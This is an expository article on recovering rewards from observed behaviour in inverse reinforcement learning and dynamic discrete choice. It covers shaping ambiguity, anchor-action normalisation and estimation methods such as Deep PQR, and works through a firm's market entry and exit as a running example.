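# Recovering rewards from behaviour: one exact reward from an anchor action, or the set of compatible rewards

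## How rewards are inferred from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward an agent is pursuing from a record of what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer writes down a reward and a computer searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Economists have long studied the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, which is dynamic because today's choice changes tomorrow's circumstances and discrete because the agent picks from a short list of options. A labour economist might want to infer what workers care about from the job offers they take or refuse. An engineer might want to infer what reward expert helicopter pilots are pursuing from a flight log that contains situations and choices but no rewards. Both examples come from Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026).

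An agent's reward matters for predicting what it will do when something changes. If nothing changes, the observed frequency of each choice is enough. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the forecasting models of his day. People's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a model built from past decision rules fails when a government uses it to predict the effects of a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give this critique as the reason for wanting the specific reward an agent faces, not just any reward that reproduces its past behaviour.

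Many different rewards produce the same behaviour. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and Stuart Russell noted in 1998 that the general problem is ill-posed even for someone who knows the optimal behaviour perfectly. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called this large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treated it as the key issue for every algorithm they proposed. Economists reached the same conclusion independently. John Rust stated in 1994 that dynamic choice models are in general not identified, meaning that the data do not determine the reward, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much the data leave undetermined.

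Many rewards can fit the same behaviour. To recover a single one, many economists assume that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. They usually set it to zero and then recover every other reward exactly. Other researchers report the full range of rewards that fit, or narrow that range by collecting more data and adding assumptions.

### A firm deciding whether to be in a market

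Both literatures describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In each period the agent is in some state s, which covers everything the researcher can observe that bears on the decision. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s' with a transition probability that depends only on s and a. Economists call the reward function r the flow payoff. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor β, which is less than 1.

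In one example, a firm starts each period either Out of a market or In it. It then chooses to be out or in, and this choice determines where it starts the next period. The firm earns a profit of 1 in each period it operates, including the period it enters. Entry costs 4. A firm that leaves sells its equipment for a scrap value of 2, and a firm that stays out gets nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

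| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Out | stay out | 0 |
| Out | enter | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| In | stay in | 1 |
| In | exit | 2 |

Entry and exit is a standard setting in economics. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) uses a richer version as one of its two applications.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state; economists call these numbers conditional choice probabilities. The value function V(s) is the discounted total the agent can expect from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first:

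Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[V(s')|s,a]

If the firm simply took the action with the higher total, counting only the rewards in the table, it would enter at the first opportunity and never leave. Real firms in the same observed position do different things, and so do real patients, drivers and workers. The usual way to allow for this is the softmax choice rule, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its Q value:

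π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Every action then has some chance, and better actions have a greater one. The value function that goes with this rule is V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b), where the sum runs over all the actions b. Put into the definition of Q, it gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + βE[log Σ_b exp Q(s',b) | s,a]

"Soft" refers to the log of summed exponentials, a smoothed version of the maximum. It is never below the largest Q value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, which for the firm is log 2, about 0.69. Q appears on both sides of the equation, but it can be found by starting from any guess, substituting it on the right, and repeating. Kang proves that each round multiplies the largest error by at most β, so there is exactly one solution and the process converges to it.

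For the firm, the solution is V(Out) = 7.63 and V(In) = 11.12. From Out, the Q value of staying out is 0.9 × 7.63 = 6.87, and the Q value of entering is −3 + 0.9 × 11.12 = 7.01. Entering is only slightly better, so the firm enters with probability 0.534. From In, the Q value of staying is 11.01 and that of exiting is 8.87. This gap is much wider, so the firm stays with probability 0.894.

An observer can learn these two probabilities by counting. Cao and colleagues note that the share of visits to a state in which the agent takes a given action converges to π(a|s) as the record grows, and that the transition probabilities can be estimated the same way. The softmax rule helps because the agent occasionally tries every action, which lets the observer see where each one leads. If the observer knew π and the transition probabilities exactly, more data would not resolve whatever remained unknown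 about the reward.

### Taste shocks and entropy

Economists and machine learning researchers both use the softmax rule, and they arrive at it by different routes.

In the econometric model, the agent always picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a taste shock, an extra payoff attached to each action in each period. The agent sees the shocks before it decides, but the researcher does not see them. Magnac and Thesmar set out three assumptions behind this model: the shocks add to the reward without interacting with it; given the observed state and action, this period's shocks carry no information about the next period's; and the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities are correct. Each of these can fail. For example, a firm with an unusually good manager this year will probably have the same manager next year, so its shocks persist. When Magnac and Thesmar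 allow for such persistence, behaviour determines even less about the reward.

The softmax rule follows when the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also known as the type I extreme value distribution. Economists favour this distribution because the largest of several Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, which gives closed-form results. The probability that action a has the highest total is exp Q(s,a) divided by Σ_b exp Q(s,b), which is the softmax rule. If the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the highest total is log Σ_b exp Q(s,b). A different mean shifts every Q value by the same constant and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

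The machine learning model has no hidden payoffs. Its agent chooses probabilities directly and gets a bonus for keeping them spread out. The measure of spread is the entropy H(q) = −Σ_a q(a) log q(a), which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. In each state the agent picks the probabilities q that maximise

Σ_a q(a)Q(s,a) + H(q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q(a) to zero gives Q(s,a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. So log q(a) equals Q(s,a) plus a term that is the same for every action, which makes q(a) proportional to exp Q(s,a). Substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ_b exp Q(s,b). The result is the same softmax rule, value function and soft Bellman equation as before.

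Kang proves that a model with mean-zero Gumbel shocks of unit scale and a model with a weight of one on entropy produce the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over every possible record of states and actions, provided they share a reward and discount factor. No such record could therefore favour one model over the other, but the two models explain behaviour differently. If a firm leaves the market in roughly one period out of ten, an economist using the shock model supposes that something unrecorded happened in those periods, perhaps that a buyer turned up for the plant. In the entropy model, the firm leaves in those periods because it randomises its choices, without any unrecorded event.

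The match does not hold for every method called maximum entropy. Cao and colleagues point out that many well-known methods give each whole trajectory a probability that grows exponentially with the reward collected along it. This amounts to treating the value function in the softmax model as constant, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp r(s,a). Such an agent is myopic because it weighs the immediate reward and ignores where its action leads.

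Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers cannot separate the scale of the reward from the weight on entropy using behaviour alone. If all of a firm's rewards double and the weight on entropy (or the size of the shocks) doubles too, the firm behaves exactly as before. Researchers in both fields therefore set the weight to one, so the firm's profit of 1 means one unit on the scale of the shocks. Converting that profit to dollars would take outside information.

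### Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged

Work on reward shaping revealed the main source of ambiguity. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a reinforcement learning system towards a distant goal, and the additions sometimes teach the system the wrong thing. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified the safe additions as those that come from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The extra reward for a move is then the difference in potential between its start and end states. Their result concerned agents that always take a best action, but it also holds for the softmax rule.

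Let Φ be any function of the state, and define a new reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

Then r̃ and r lead to exactly the same policy. The proof, which Kang gives in full, takes a few lines. Guess that the Q values for the new reward are Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding the same number to every Q value in a state raises the log of summed exponentials by that number, so the new value function would be V(s) + Φ(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃:

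r̃(s,a) + βE[V(s') + Φ(s')|s,a] = r(s,a) + Φ(s) + βE[V(s')|s,a] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

The two terms in E[Φ(s')] cancel, leaving the guess, so the guess satisfies the equation. Since the equation has only one solution, the guess is correct. In the softmax rule, the factor exp Φ(s) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the policy is unchanged.

For the firm, let Φ(Out) = 0 and Φ(In) = c, where c is any number. The reward for staying out remains zero. The scrap value becomes 2 + c, the entry cost 4 + c and the operating profit 1 + 0.1c. For every c, the firm enters with probability 0.534 and stays with probability 0.894.

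| c | Scrap value | Entry cost | Operating profit | V(In) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 | 0 | 0.6 | 7.12 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 9.12 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 11.12 |
| 10 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 21.12 |

The rows describe very different businesses, but an observer who sees only when firms enter and exit cannot tell them apart. In the first row, entry is free and the firm pays 2 to exit, as a mine might if it has to clean up its site. In the last row, the firm pays a large sum to enter and recovers most of it when it exits.

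The reason is that c works like a deposit. A firm pays an extra c when it enters and gets c back when it leaves. In every period it operates, including the first, it collects interest of 0.1c, which exactly compensates it for waiting when the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted payments sum to zero however long the firm stays, so the deposit gives it no reason to change when it enters or leaves. A firm already in the market is better off by c because it already has a deposit, but it gains the same amount whichever action it takes, so its choice doesn't change either.

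Choices reveal how complete courses of action compare. Magnac and Thesmar show that, given β and the distribution of the shocks, the data fix the difference in value between two plans. One plan takes some action now and the reference action next period, the other takes the reference action both times, and both continue optimally afterwards. With staying out as the reference action, a firm that enters now and leaves next period gets −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2 compared with one that stays out throughout. The last row of the table gives the same total, −12 + 0.9 × 12 = −1.2. Behaviour therefore determines the discounted total for entering and then leaving, but not how that total is split between the two steps.

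### Shaping is the only ambiguity, and how large it is

So far the argument has produced one family of rewards that fit. Under the softmax rule, with the transition probabilities and the discount factor known, there are no others. Two rewards r₁ and r₂ give the same policy if and only if

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

for some function Φ of the state. Magnac and Thesmar gave the econometric version of this result in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it for the entropy-regularised model. The new half of the claim follows from the softmax rule once it is in logarithms, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). If two rewards share a policy, then Q₁ − V₁ and Q₂ − V₂ are the same function. Write out each Q as reward plus discounted future value, rearrange, and the equation above appears with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

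This depends on the softmax rule. An agent that always chooses the best action leaves a larger set of compatible rewards, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) describes all the reward transformations that leave such an agent's optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had also proved a converse, though a weaker one, showing that potential-based shaping combined with positive rescaling is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when nothing further is assumed about the environment. In a single environment with known transition probabilities, an agent that always chooses the best action will behave identically under many rewards that are not related by potential-based shaping.

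Cao and colleagues put the converse in a form that makes the freedom plain. Choose any value function whatever, one number for each state. Then there is exactly one reward that yields both the observed policy and that value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a]

The observed policy does not restrict V. In their account, this is the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, because a Q value combines the immediate reward with the value of the states that follow, and choices show only how Q values compare.

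Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With A actions and X states, there are AX rewards to find but only (A−1)X independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The X numbers left undetermined, one for each state, are the values of Φ. With five actions and a thousand states, for example, a researcher must recover 5,000 rewards from 4,000 probabilities. Recording behaviour for longer or including more actions doesn't remove the shortfall, and dividing the states more finely increases it.

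The firm has four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two free numbers, c and the reward for staying out. The table of equivalent rewards held the reward for staying out at zero, but a firm that stays out may well be doing something else with its money. If Φ(Out) equals d, the reward for staying out is 0.1d, and the rewards for entry and exit adjust to match.

The simplest compatible reward sets V to zero in every state, which fixes both free numbers. This gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), so the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward that explains the policy, as van der Laan and colleagues stress. For the firm, the reward is −0.76 for staying out, −0.63 for entering, −0.11 for staying in and −2.25 for exit. Entering is slightly better than staying out, and exit is much worse than staying in. No action is an investment with a later payoff, because the firm is worth the same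 in both states. This is an absurd description of a business, yet it fits every observation as well as the true reward does, so fit to behaviour can't tell us which compatible reward is the true one.

All of this takes the discount factor as given, but choices alone do not reveal the discount factor either. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 proof that any model of a forward-looking agent has a static counterpart, with β equal to zero, that fits equally well. The firm's static counterpart cares only about the present period, earns a profit of 2.14, pays 2 to enter and gets nothing for scrap. It enters with probability 0.534 and stays with probability 0.894. Magnac and Thesmar prove the general result for a two-period model. Once the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action are fixed, exactly one set of remaining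 rewards fits the data. Fixing them at different values gives a different set of rewards that fits equally well.

Van der Laan and colleagues treat β as known, as most people in both fields do, because learning it from choices requires further assumptions or other sources of information. The convention is reasonable, but it means that the claim "shaping is the only ambiguity" applies only after a researcher has settled β, the form of the shocks and the unit of measurement.

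### Point identification, set identification and counterfactuals

Magnac and Thesmar call two versions of a model observationally equivalent if they imply the same choice probabilities in every state. The compatible set, also called the feasible set or the identified set, contains every reward function that is observationally equivalent to the one behind the data. Point identification means that the data and the assumptions together leave exactly one possible answer. Set identification, or partial identification, means that they leave a range of answers, which the researcher reports.

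With β known and the reward for staying out equal to zero, the firm's compatible set is a line: scrap value 2 + c, entry cost 4 + c and profit 1 + 0.1c, for every c. Suppose someone who knows the used-equipment trade can say that the scrap value lies between 0 and 3. Then c lies between −2 and 1, the entry cost between 2 and 5, and the profit between 0.8 and 1.1. This is set identification, and it bounds the profit fairly tightly. If the same person knows that the scrap value is exactly 2, then c is 0 and only one member of the set remains. A normalisation also picks out one member, but it is a rule for choosing a representative and requires no knowledge of equipment.

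Identification depends on the question being asked. The data do not determine the entry cost, but they do determine the difference between the entry cost and the scrap value, which is 2 for every reward on the line. So a researcher who cannot recover the reward may still be able to answer a client's question. Most clients want a counterfactual, which is a prediction of behaviour or welfare under rewards, transitions or options that differ from those observed. Kalouptsidi and colleagues define the term to include a change to any part of the model, including the list of actions, the states, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. They count a counterfactual as identified when every reward in the compatible set leads to the same prediction.

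Suppose a government wants more firms in the market and considers two schemes. The first pays every entrant a grant of 1, which adds 1 to the reward for entering whatever the entry cost c is. The second refunds a quarter of c. If c is 4, the refund is 1 and the two schemes are the same. If c is 2, the refund is 0.5, and if c is 0, the refund is 0. The firm's past behaviour fits all three values of c equally well, so we can't predict the effect of the second scheme without getting c from another source.

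## The case for fixing one action's reward and recovering the rest

Behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state. Knowing one action's reward in every state supplies the missing numbers, so many economists take one action's reward as given and recover all the others from behaviour.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that economists follow this practice because they want the exact reward, which they use to simulate the effect of a change, such as sending customers a coupon. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually look for a set of rewards compatible with the data instead. Kang and colleagues argue that simulating such changes is impossible when the reward is known only up to shaping. This is true of the refund of a quarter of the entry cost, but not of the flat grant to entrants, which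 has the same effect under every compatible reward.

### From bus engines to airline routes

The standard example is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to a course notebook by the economist Fedor Iskhakov, each bus came in for repair once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and a new engine. Rust admitted that few people would care about Zurcher or his engines, but he wanted a case simple enough to demonstrate a method.

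Rust wrote the reward as a formula with a few unknown parameters, rather than recovering a separate reward for every mileage and action, and looked for the values that best explained Zurcher's choices. Kang describes engine replacement as the anchor in this model, with a payoff the researcher specifies rather than estimates. But Shum's *Lecture notes* on Rust's article list the replacement cost among the model's parameters, alongside the maintenance cost parameters, and van der Laan and colleagues also treat it as estimated. So Kang's description is probably a simplification, and the known numbers must enter the bus model in some other way.

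Rust's method solves Zurcher's whole decision problem again for every guess at the parameters. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) reduced this work by calculating future values from the probabilities of the agent's choices. *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) states the theorem behind the method, that the values of the actions and the probabilities of choosing them map one-to-one. Strictly, the probabilities give only the differences between values. Under the softmax rule, the difference between two actions' values is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. If Zurcher replaces the engine in one visit out of ten at some mileage, the Q value of maintenance exceeds that of replacement by log 9, or about 2.2. The working-paper version of the 1993 paper (Hotz and Miller,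 1992) applied the method to parents' decisions about contraception, using the National Fertility Survey.

Now suppose that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage, that a bus with a new engine costs nothing to maintain, and that mechanics fit the replacement before the month's driving. If the engine is already new, maintaining it and replacing it lead to the same future, so the difference in Q is the replacement cost, which can be calculated from the log ratio at zero mileage. Like an anchor, these assumptions supply one number per mileage. The constant replacement cost reduces the replacement rewards to one unknown, and the free maintenance of a new engine makes it possible to find that unknown. In practice, hardly anyone replaces a new engine, so an estimate of the replacement cost has to rely on the formula for maintenance at higher mileages.

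Magnac and Thesmar dropped the formula and let the reward take any value in each state. Their uniqueness result is for two periods, so they assume that both the anchor action's present reward and its future value are known. If the same problem repeats indefinitely, knowing the anchor's reward in every state is enough, because future values follow from the same rewards.

In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) used the assumption in inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks. They let the anchor's reward be any known function g(s) of the state, most commonly zero. They justified zero by arguing that a firm typically earns nothing from a product it doesn't sell or a market it doesn't enter. In their application, 11 airlines decide which of 1,770 city pairs to serve, and the anchor is staying out of a market.

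The rival approach at the time was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. It could recover the reward only if the reward depended on the state alone and each action had a deterministic outcome. Geng and colleagues consider it more realistic in many settings to assume that one action's reward is known. Their argument is persuasive for airlines, since an airline's reward in a given market surely depends on whether it enters, and no airline knows exactly how its rivals will respond.

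### The proof

Kang proves that exactly one reward function is possible if the researcher knows the policy π, the transition probabilities, the discount factor β and the anchor action's reward, r(s,anchor) = g(s). He sets g to zero, but the same argument holds for any known g.

The first step takes logarithms of the softmax rule, which gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting the same equation for the anchor removes V(s):

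log π(a|s) − log π(anchor|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,anchor)

The left-hand side is known, so the researcher can compute the Q values of all the other actions in a state from the anchor's Q value there.

The second step finds the value function. There are two ways to write the anchor's Q value. By the softmax rule, it is V(s) + log π(anchor|s). By the definition of Q, it is g(s) + βE[V(s')|s,anchor]. Setting these equal gives

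V(s) = g(s) + βE[V(s')|s,anchor] − log π(anchor|s)

This gives one equation and one unknown for each state. The equations do not contain the unknown rewards of the other actions, and they are linear in V, unlike the soft Bellman equation.

The equation has only one solution for V. If we put two different guesses for V into the right-hand side and subtract the results, g(s) and log π(anchor|s) cancel because they are the same for both guesses. This leaves β times the average difference between the guesses over the next states. The average can't exceed the largest difference, so each substitution shrinks the largest difference to at most β times its previous size. Two distinct solutions would stay the same distance apart after substitution, which is impossible when β is below 1. Repeated substitution from any starting guess therefore converges to the one solution.

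In the third step the researcher calculates Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) for every action and subtracts the discounted future value:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βE[V(s')|s,a]

This completes the proof.

In the equation for V, the term −log π(anchor|s) equals V(s) − Q(s,anchor), which is what the agent gains in this period from being free to choose instead of having to take the anchor. This gain is close to zero when the agent almost always takes the anchor, and it grows as the agent takes the anchor less often. V(s) is the discounted total of the anchor's rewards and these gains along the path the agent would follow if it took the anchor forever. Geng and colleagues describe the calculation as solving a decision problem with only one available action, which is far easier than solving the agent's own problem.

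### The firm with being out fixed at zero

In the earlier example of the firm, we can choose being out of the market as the anchor action and set its reward to zero in both states. This action covers both staying out and exiting. It puts the firm in the Out state next period, whichever state the firm starts in.

A firm in state Out stays out with probability 0.466, and −log 0.466 is 0.763. So V(Out) = 0.9V(Out) + 0.763, which gives V(Out) = 7.63. A firm in state In exits with probability 0.106, and −log 0.106 is about 2.25. So V(In) = 0.9 × 7.63 + 2.25 = 9.12.

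The reward for entering is log 0.534 + 7.63 − 0.9 × 9.12, or about −1.2. The reward for staying in is log 0.894 + 9.12 − 0.9 × 9.12, or about 0.8.

| State | Action | Recovered reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Out | enter | −1.2 | −3 |
| In | stay in | 0.8 | 1 |
| In | exit | 0 | 2 |

The recovered profit is 0.8, the entry cost is 2 and the scrap value is 0, which is the c = −2 row in the earlier table of equivalent rewards. This is not the true reward, because the firm really gets 2 for its equipment when it leaves. The anchor was wrong about exit, which made the recovered profit and entry cost wrong too. The researcher could not detect the error from the record of entries and exits, because the recovered reward fits the firm's behaviour.

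With the correct anchor, g(Out) = 0 and g(In) = 2, the same steps give V(In) = 11.12, a profit of 1 and an entry cost of 4. The theorem guarantees the true reward only if g is correct.

Kang allows the anchor action to differ between states, which is useful when the researcher knows different things about different states. Suppose the firm's accounts show an operating profit of 1, but nobody knows what its equipment would sell for. The researcher can fix the reward for staying out at 0 in the Out state and the reward for staying in at 1 in the In state. The equation for In is then V(In) = 1 + 0.9V(In) + 0.112, which again gives V(In) = 11.12. The researcher can recover the scrap value of 2 and the entry cost of 4 without valuing the equipment.

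A researcher could also anchor on being in the market, setting its reward to zero in both states. Staying out then has a reward of −0.6, and exiting has a reward of −2.6. These rewards describe a firm that gets nothing from operating and pays to be out of business, yet this firm behaves just like the real one. Kang and colleagues note that the choice of anchor and the value assigned to it have no effect on the policy, so any choice is enough to find one compatible reward. But the choice matters a great deal for recovering the true reward, and whether an action's true reward is zero is a separate question about the agent.

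### What exact recovery also requires

Besides the anchor, the proof needs the distribution of the taste shocks to turn probabilities into differences in Q. Magnac and Thesmar's version works for any known distribution, with a different formula in place of the log ratio. The formula matters most for rare choices. If the firm stays in with probability 0.894, Gumbel shocks imply a difference in Q of 2.14, and normal shocks with the same variance imply 2.27. If an agent picks one of two actions only once in a thousand visits, Gumbel shocks imply a difference of 6.9 and normal shocks imply 5.6.

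The recovered rewards also depend on the assumed scale of the shocks. If the anchor's reward is zero everywhere, doubling that scale doubles every recovered reward and keeps their proportions the same. If the anchor's reward is not zero, the proportions can change. For example, if the researcher correctly sets the scrap value at 2 but assumes shocks twice their true size, the recovered profit is 1.8 instead of 1, and the recovered entry cost is 6 instead of 4.

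The researcher must also supply the discount factor, β. If the firm's reward for being out is fixed at zero, the recovered profit is 2.14 − 1.48β, which is 0.80 when β is 0.9 and 0.73 when β is 0.95. The recovered entry cost is 2 at every value of β. A wrong discount factor would therefore make the recovered profit wrong, but the recovered entry cost would still be correct if the scrap value really is zero.

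The researcher also needs to know the transition probabilities, and the agent must believe the same ones. Magnac and Thesmar call their version of this assumption quite strong. Their state variables include calendar time, so agents with correct beliefs know about economy-wide shocks in advance. If the firms in a sample expected a boom but a recession followed, a researcher who uses the actual transition probabilities would mistake the over-optimism behind their entry decisions for high profits or low entry costs.

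Finally, the agent must take the anchor with positive probability in every state, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The softmax rule guarantees this in theory, but an action with a probability of 0.001 may never appear in a few hundred visits to a state, which leaves the researcher with no usable estimate of its log probability. Estimating the probability as 0.002 when it is 0.001 lowers the estimated value of that state by at least 0.69. Geng and colleagues warn that the logarithm diverges as probabilities approach zero and suggest capping them, which keeps the numbers finite but introduces its own error.

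This favours an anchor that the agent uses often. Staying out of a market is a good anchor for potential entrants because it is common, but engine replacement is a poor anchor for buses with low mileage because it is rare. The firm in the example exits only about one time in ten, so a short record would give a much rougher value for In than for Out.

Kang and colleagues claim to recover the exact reward only for states that the agent reaches with positive probability, since the data contain nothing about the others. The calculation for these states doesn't depend on any others, because the agent sometimes takes the anchor action in each state it visits and so also visits the states that action leads to.

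### When the agent always picks the best action

Everything so far depends on the agent sometimes choosing actions that are not the best. An agent that always chooses the best action reveals only the inequalities Q(s,best) ≥ Q(s,a), and knowing the anchor's reward doesn't turn them into equations.

Suppose the firm has no taste shocks and no reason to randomise. It enters as soon as it can and never leaves. Fix the reward for being out at zero in both states, and let p ≥ 0 be the profit and k ≥ 0 the entry cost. Operating forever is worth p/(1 − 0.9) = 10p. A firm outside the market gets 10p − k if it enters now and 0.9(10p − k) if it enters a period later, so it enters now as long as k is no more than 10p. Once inside, it has no reason to leave and pay the entry cost again.

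So every combination of profit p and entry cost k fits if k is between 0 and 10p. For example, a profit of 0.8 with an entry cost of 2 fits, and so does a profit of 5 with an entry cost of 40. The anchor fixes the reward of being out but leaves a region of possible rewards for being in, whereas under the softmax rule it left a single point.

The log ratio shows what goes wrong. If σ is the scale of the shocks, or the weight on entropy, the difference between two Q values is

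Q(s,a) − Q(s,anchor) = σ[log π(a|s) − log π(anchor|s)]

As σ shrinks to zero, the agent stops taking inferior actions and the logarithms of their probabilities fall without limit. The product of σ and such a logarithm could be any number, so only the sign of the difference can be recovered, not its size.

Zurcher's case is similar. Shum points out that without shocks, the model has Zurcher replace every engine that has reached a certain mileage and no engine below it. A researcher could find this cutoff in the data, but many combinations of maintenance and replacement costs would produce the same one. The data would also contradict the model if Zurcher replaced one engine at 20,000 miles and kept another at the same mileage. With shocks, the share of engines he replaces at each mileage measures how close he is to being indifferent between replacing an engine and keeping it.

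The economists' method therefore needs behaviour that looks partly random, and it uses that randomness to measure rewards precisely. Geng and colleagues argue that this is realistic for people, who almost always act on information that the statistician lacks. Their argument is a reason to expect shocks, but it doesn't show that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which the exact rewards also depend on.

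### Fixing an average instead of one action

An anchor is the simplest of a wider family of normalisations. Van der Laan and colleagues show that a researcher can recover a unique reward by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σ_a ν(a|s)r(s,a) = g(s)

Here ν is a reference policy, which gives the actions in each state non-negative weights that sum to one, and g is again a known function of the state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor. Equal weights with g set to zero make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

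The proof is nearly the same. Every compatible reward has the form log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s')|s,a] for some V. Averaging this over actions with the weights ν and rearranging gives

V(s) = g(s) − Σ_a ν(a|s) log π(a|s) + βE_ν[V(s')|s]

where E_ν averages over the next states that follow when the action is drawn from ν. This is the anchor equation with averages in place of the anchor's own terms, and it has one solution for the same reason. For a given ν, each choice of g therefore picks out one compatible reward, and each compatible reward corresponds to one g.

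For the firm, the sum-to-zero rule gives 0.15 for staying out, −0.15 for entering, 0.85 for staying in and −0.85 for exiting. The symmetry makes these numbers convenient, but there is no economic reason for a business's rewards to cancel this way. A researcher who adopts the rule without further evidence has chosen one member of the compatible set.

The averaged version is more useful when the researcher has measured the average. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using auxiliary data in which actions were drawn from ν and the rewards recorded, so that g(s) is the mean reward observed in state s. For example, a trial might assign each firm to be in or out of the market by coin toss and report only the average payoff for firms starting in each state. In the units of the shocks, those averages would be −1.5 for firms starting outside the market and 1.5 for firms starting inside it. The researcher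 could combine these two averages with the choice probabilities of firms that decide for themselves to recover the true profit of 1, entry cost of 4 and scrap value of 2, even though the trial did not measure any of the three separately.

The same work also allows the researcher to fix the long-run value of following ν from each state, instead of its average immediate reward. If that value is h(s), the Bellman equation gives the required average reward, g(s) = h(s) − βE_ν[h(s')|s]. For instance, an appraiser who knew what a business would be worth in each state under a fixed operating plan could supply h(s) without knowing the payoff of any single action.

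## How an anchored reward is estimated from data, and how well it works

The anchor theorem assumes that the policy and the transition probabilities are known. A researcher has to estimate both from a finite record of states, actions and next states. Counting is enough for the firm in the example, which has only two states. But an airline's position in a market depends on distance, population, competitors and much else, so the same state almost never occurs twice. Researchers therefore fit a flexible function, usually a neural network, which uses observations from similar states to estimate the probabilities in each state.

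### Deep PQR: the policy, then Q, then the reward

Geng and colleagues' Deep PQR estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward, in that order. It gets the policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and discards the reward that this method also produces. Any other method of estimating choice probabilities would also work.

The second step finds the anchor's Q value, using only the observations in which the agent took the anchor. The researcher starts from a guess h(s), such as zero everywhere, and gives each of these observations a label:

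y = g(s) + β[h(s') − log π(anchor|s')]

The researcher then trains a network to predict the label from the state, uses its predictions as the new h, and repeats. A regression predicts the average label, so it averages over next states without a separate model of the transitions.

For the firm, the anchor action is to be out of the market, with its reward set to zero. This action always leads to the state Out, where −log π(anchor|Out) is 0.763. The first round gives 0.9 × 0.763 = 0.69 in both states, the second gives 1.30, and later rounds rise towards the correct value of 6.87. Each round shrinks the remaining gap by a tenth, so it takes 44 rounds to get within 1%.

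The log ratios of the choice probabilities then give the Q values of the other actions. In the third step, one more regression predicts V(s') from the state and action, and the reward is Q minus β times that prediction.

Geng and colleagues prove a bound on the average error of the recovered reward. The bound is the sum of terms for the error in the policy, the errors of the networks, stopping after finitely many rounds, and sampling noise. The policy term is at most 2ε/(1−β), where β is the discount factor and ε is the largest error in any log probability. This is 20ε at β = 0.9 and 40ε at β = 0.95. The factor 1/(1−β) appears because each label contains the discounted estimate for the next state, so an error that recurs every period accumulates. Ordinary methods of this kind, which have to choose among actions, have a bound containing 1/(1−β)², which is 100 at β = 0.9, where 1/(1−β) is 10.

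Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose a researcher estimates the firm's probability of staying out as 0.443 when it is 0.466, an error of 0.05 in the logarithm. The estimate of V(Out) is then too high by 0.5. But V(In) is too high by nearly the same amount, so most of the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one discounted value from the other. The reward for entering is wrong by 0.14 and the profit by 0.05, though the bound allows errors of up to 1. The harder condition to meet is that ε must cover every state and action, including actions so rare that their log probabilities may be badly wrong.

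### Fitting the choices and the anchor's equation together

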